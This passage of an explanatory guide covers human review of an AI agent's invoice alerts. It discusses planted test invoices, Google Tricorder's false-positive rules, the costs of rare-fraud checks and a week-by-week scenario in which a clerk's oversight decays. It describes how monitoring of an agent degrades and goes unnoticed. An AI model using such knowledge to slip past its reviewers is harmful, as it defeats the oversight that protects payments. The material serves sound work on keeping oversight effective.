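A planted invoice must never lead to a real payment, so the payment system should recognise its hidden identifier and refuse the transfer even if the clerk approves it. The software should reveal the test as soon as the clerk makes a decision or starts to call the supplier. It should also remove unanswered tests at the end of the day, and keep all tests out of the accounts and the predictive value figures. This cleanup should run separately from the agent, so that an agent crash can't leave a false invoice behind.

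Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss test errors. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may start trying to improve their scores. The company should tell clerks that it plants errors and what it does with the results. If it punishes misses, clerks have a reason to concentrate on spotting tests.

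### How Google handles noisy checks

Tricorder, Google's static analysis platform, examines code for likely mistakes without running it and displays warnings while developers review a proposed change. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning is correct. Google's software engineering book, on the Abseil website, explains that developers react to correct but unimportant warnings just as they react to false ones.

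Tricorder records developers' clicks on its warnings. Developers can mark a warning "not useful", ask the code's author to fix it, or apply a suggested fix. The not-useful rate is the share of these clicks that are "not useful".

According to Sadowski and colleagues, Google put a check on probation when its rate reached 10%, and the check's author had to show progress. Above 25%, Google could turn the check off immediately, although it usually worked with the author instead. By 2018, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the team disabled any check above 10% until its author had improved it. One of the developers had chosen the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seemed to satisfy the tool's users.

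The click rate doesn't count warnings that people silently ignore, as Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the invoice clerk acts on 19 of 100 alerts, marks one "not useful" and ignores 80. The not-useful rate is 5% (one of the 20 alerts that got a response), well within Google's limit, but by Google's definition 81% of the alerts are effective false positives.

Complaints help show what is wrong with a check. About once a week, a developer complained that a Google check had miscounted the values in a line of code. The check was right every time, because the developers were using a type of placeholder that the function they were calling didn't accept. Google rewrote the check's message to say which placeholder the function accepted, and the complaints stopped.

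### Checks that guard against rare disasters

Google's rule could remove a check whose alerts are almost always false but which occasionally prevents a large loss. Suppose the bank-details check raises 500 alerts a year, and two of those are for attempts to steal €20,000. If only a blocked theft counts as action, 99.6% of the alerts are effective false positives, and Google's rule would disable the check.

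Yet reviewing all 500 alerts costs €750 a year at three minutes each. If the clerk stops 60% of the attempts, the check saves an average of €24,000. A quarter without any attempts is also weak evidence that the check is useless, because if two attempts a year come at random times, about 61% of quarters will have none.

Sadowski and colleagues also require a warning to occur often enough to be noticeable, which would exclude many checks of this kind. These rules suit Google's ordinary code, where engineers can release a correction easily. For some security and privacy checks, Google instead has specialist teams examine the results without interrupting other developers.

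The invoice company should judge the bank-details check by its expected savings and count a completed call to the supplier as acting on the alert. The check easily meets Google's limit if the clerk calls every time. Skipped calls are an early sign that the clerk is ignoring the alerts.

Planting one fraud a week would raise the share of these alerts that contain a fraud from 0.4% to about 9%. People tend to respond more when more alarms are real, so this may keep the clerk alert. If it does, the measured catch rate would apply only while the planting continued.

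### A weekly review

Each week, the company could rank its checks by how much time the clerk spent on alerts that needed no action. Someone would then read ten recent alerts from each of the three worst checks. If a check is wrong, an engineer should fix it or change its threshold. If it is right but people misunderstand its alerts, someone should rewrite the message. As in alarm rationalisation, the company can retire a check if nobody needs to act on its alerts.

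Before retiring a check, the company should find out which past errors only that check caught. The check can then keep running for a month without alerting anyone, while a colleague reviews a sample of what it would have flagged.

Jarmak recommends that every line in an agent's standing instructions have an owner, a reason, a failure it is meant to affect, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. The same record would work for a muted or retired check. For example:

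| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Mute the name-mismatch alert for Halden Packaging |
| Owner | Accounts supervisor |
| Reason | The accounts database still has the old name |
| Errors this could hide | Agent chooses the wrong supplier on a Halden invoice |
| Review | After one week, or sooner if Halden's bank details change |
| End | When someone has updated the database |

### Measuring again after a change

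The company should measure its checks again whenever it changes the model, prompt or tools. Jarmak gives the same advice for monitors, and also recommends measuring again when the mix of cases changes. When the invoice company adopts the better model, the share of filtered alerts that are real falls from 90% to 46%. The company would probably notice the drop if it labelled the next 20 alerts, because about nine would be real instead of 18.

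The company can also run its stored test errors through the checks before a new version goes live. This shows whether the hit rate has changed and takes none of the clerk's time. The company needs to retest the clerk's own catch rate a few weeks later, because people need time to learn that the alerts have become less reliable.

Changes to a check can cause the same problem. The not-useful rate of one Tricorder check, which examined Java documentation comments, had fallen below 10% when a bug in week 24 of 2014 made complaints jump. The developer found the cause from the click records and bug reports, but the fix did not reach users until week 33.

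### Three months at the invoice company

Suppose that in week 3 the company gives its original agent a new document reader that rounds tax differently. The totals check now raises 20 extra false alerts a day. The queue grows from 24 alerts to 44, and the share that are real falls from 90% to 49%. If nobody corrects the problem, the warning signs might appear in this order:

| Week | Warning sign | Response |
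|---|---|---|
| 3 | Only 49% of alerts are real | Label a day's alerts, find the rounding difference and fix the reader or the check |
| 5 | Typical reading time falls from three minutes to 50 seconds, although the display has not changed | Recheck 20 closed alerts and ask the clerk which ones seem pointless |
| 7 | Clerk closes 70% of alerts as false, but only 51% are | Reopen the closed alerts, hold any unpaid invoices among them and bring in a second reviewer |
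| 9 | Clerk mutes the totals check for 15 suppliers | Restore the check, review the invoices it missed and fix the cause of the false alerts |
| 11 | Clerk catches 9 of 20 planted errors | Have a second person approve flagged payments until a new test gives a better result |
| 12 | A supplier reports a wrong payment | Find out whether an alert fired and who closed it, then search for similar payments |

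By week 7, the clerk is closing about 31 alerts a day as false when only about 22 are. The clerk is therefore dismissing at least eight real errors a day, and a colleague who rechecks 20 of those closed alerts should find about five real errors.

The muting in week 9 shortens the queue and may raise the predictive value of the remaining alerts. A manager who looked only at those two figures would think the problem was going away.
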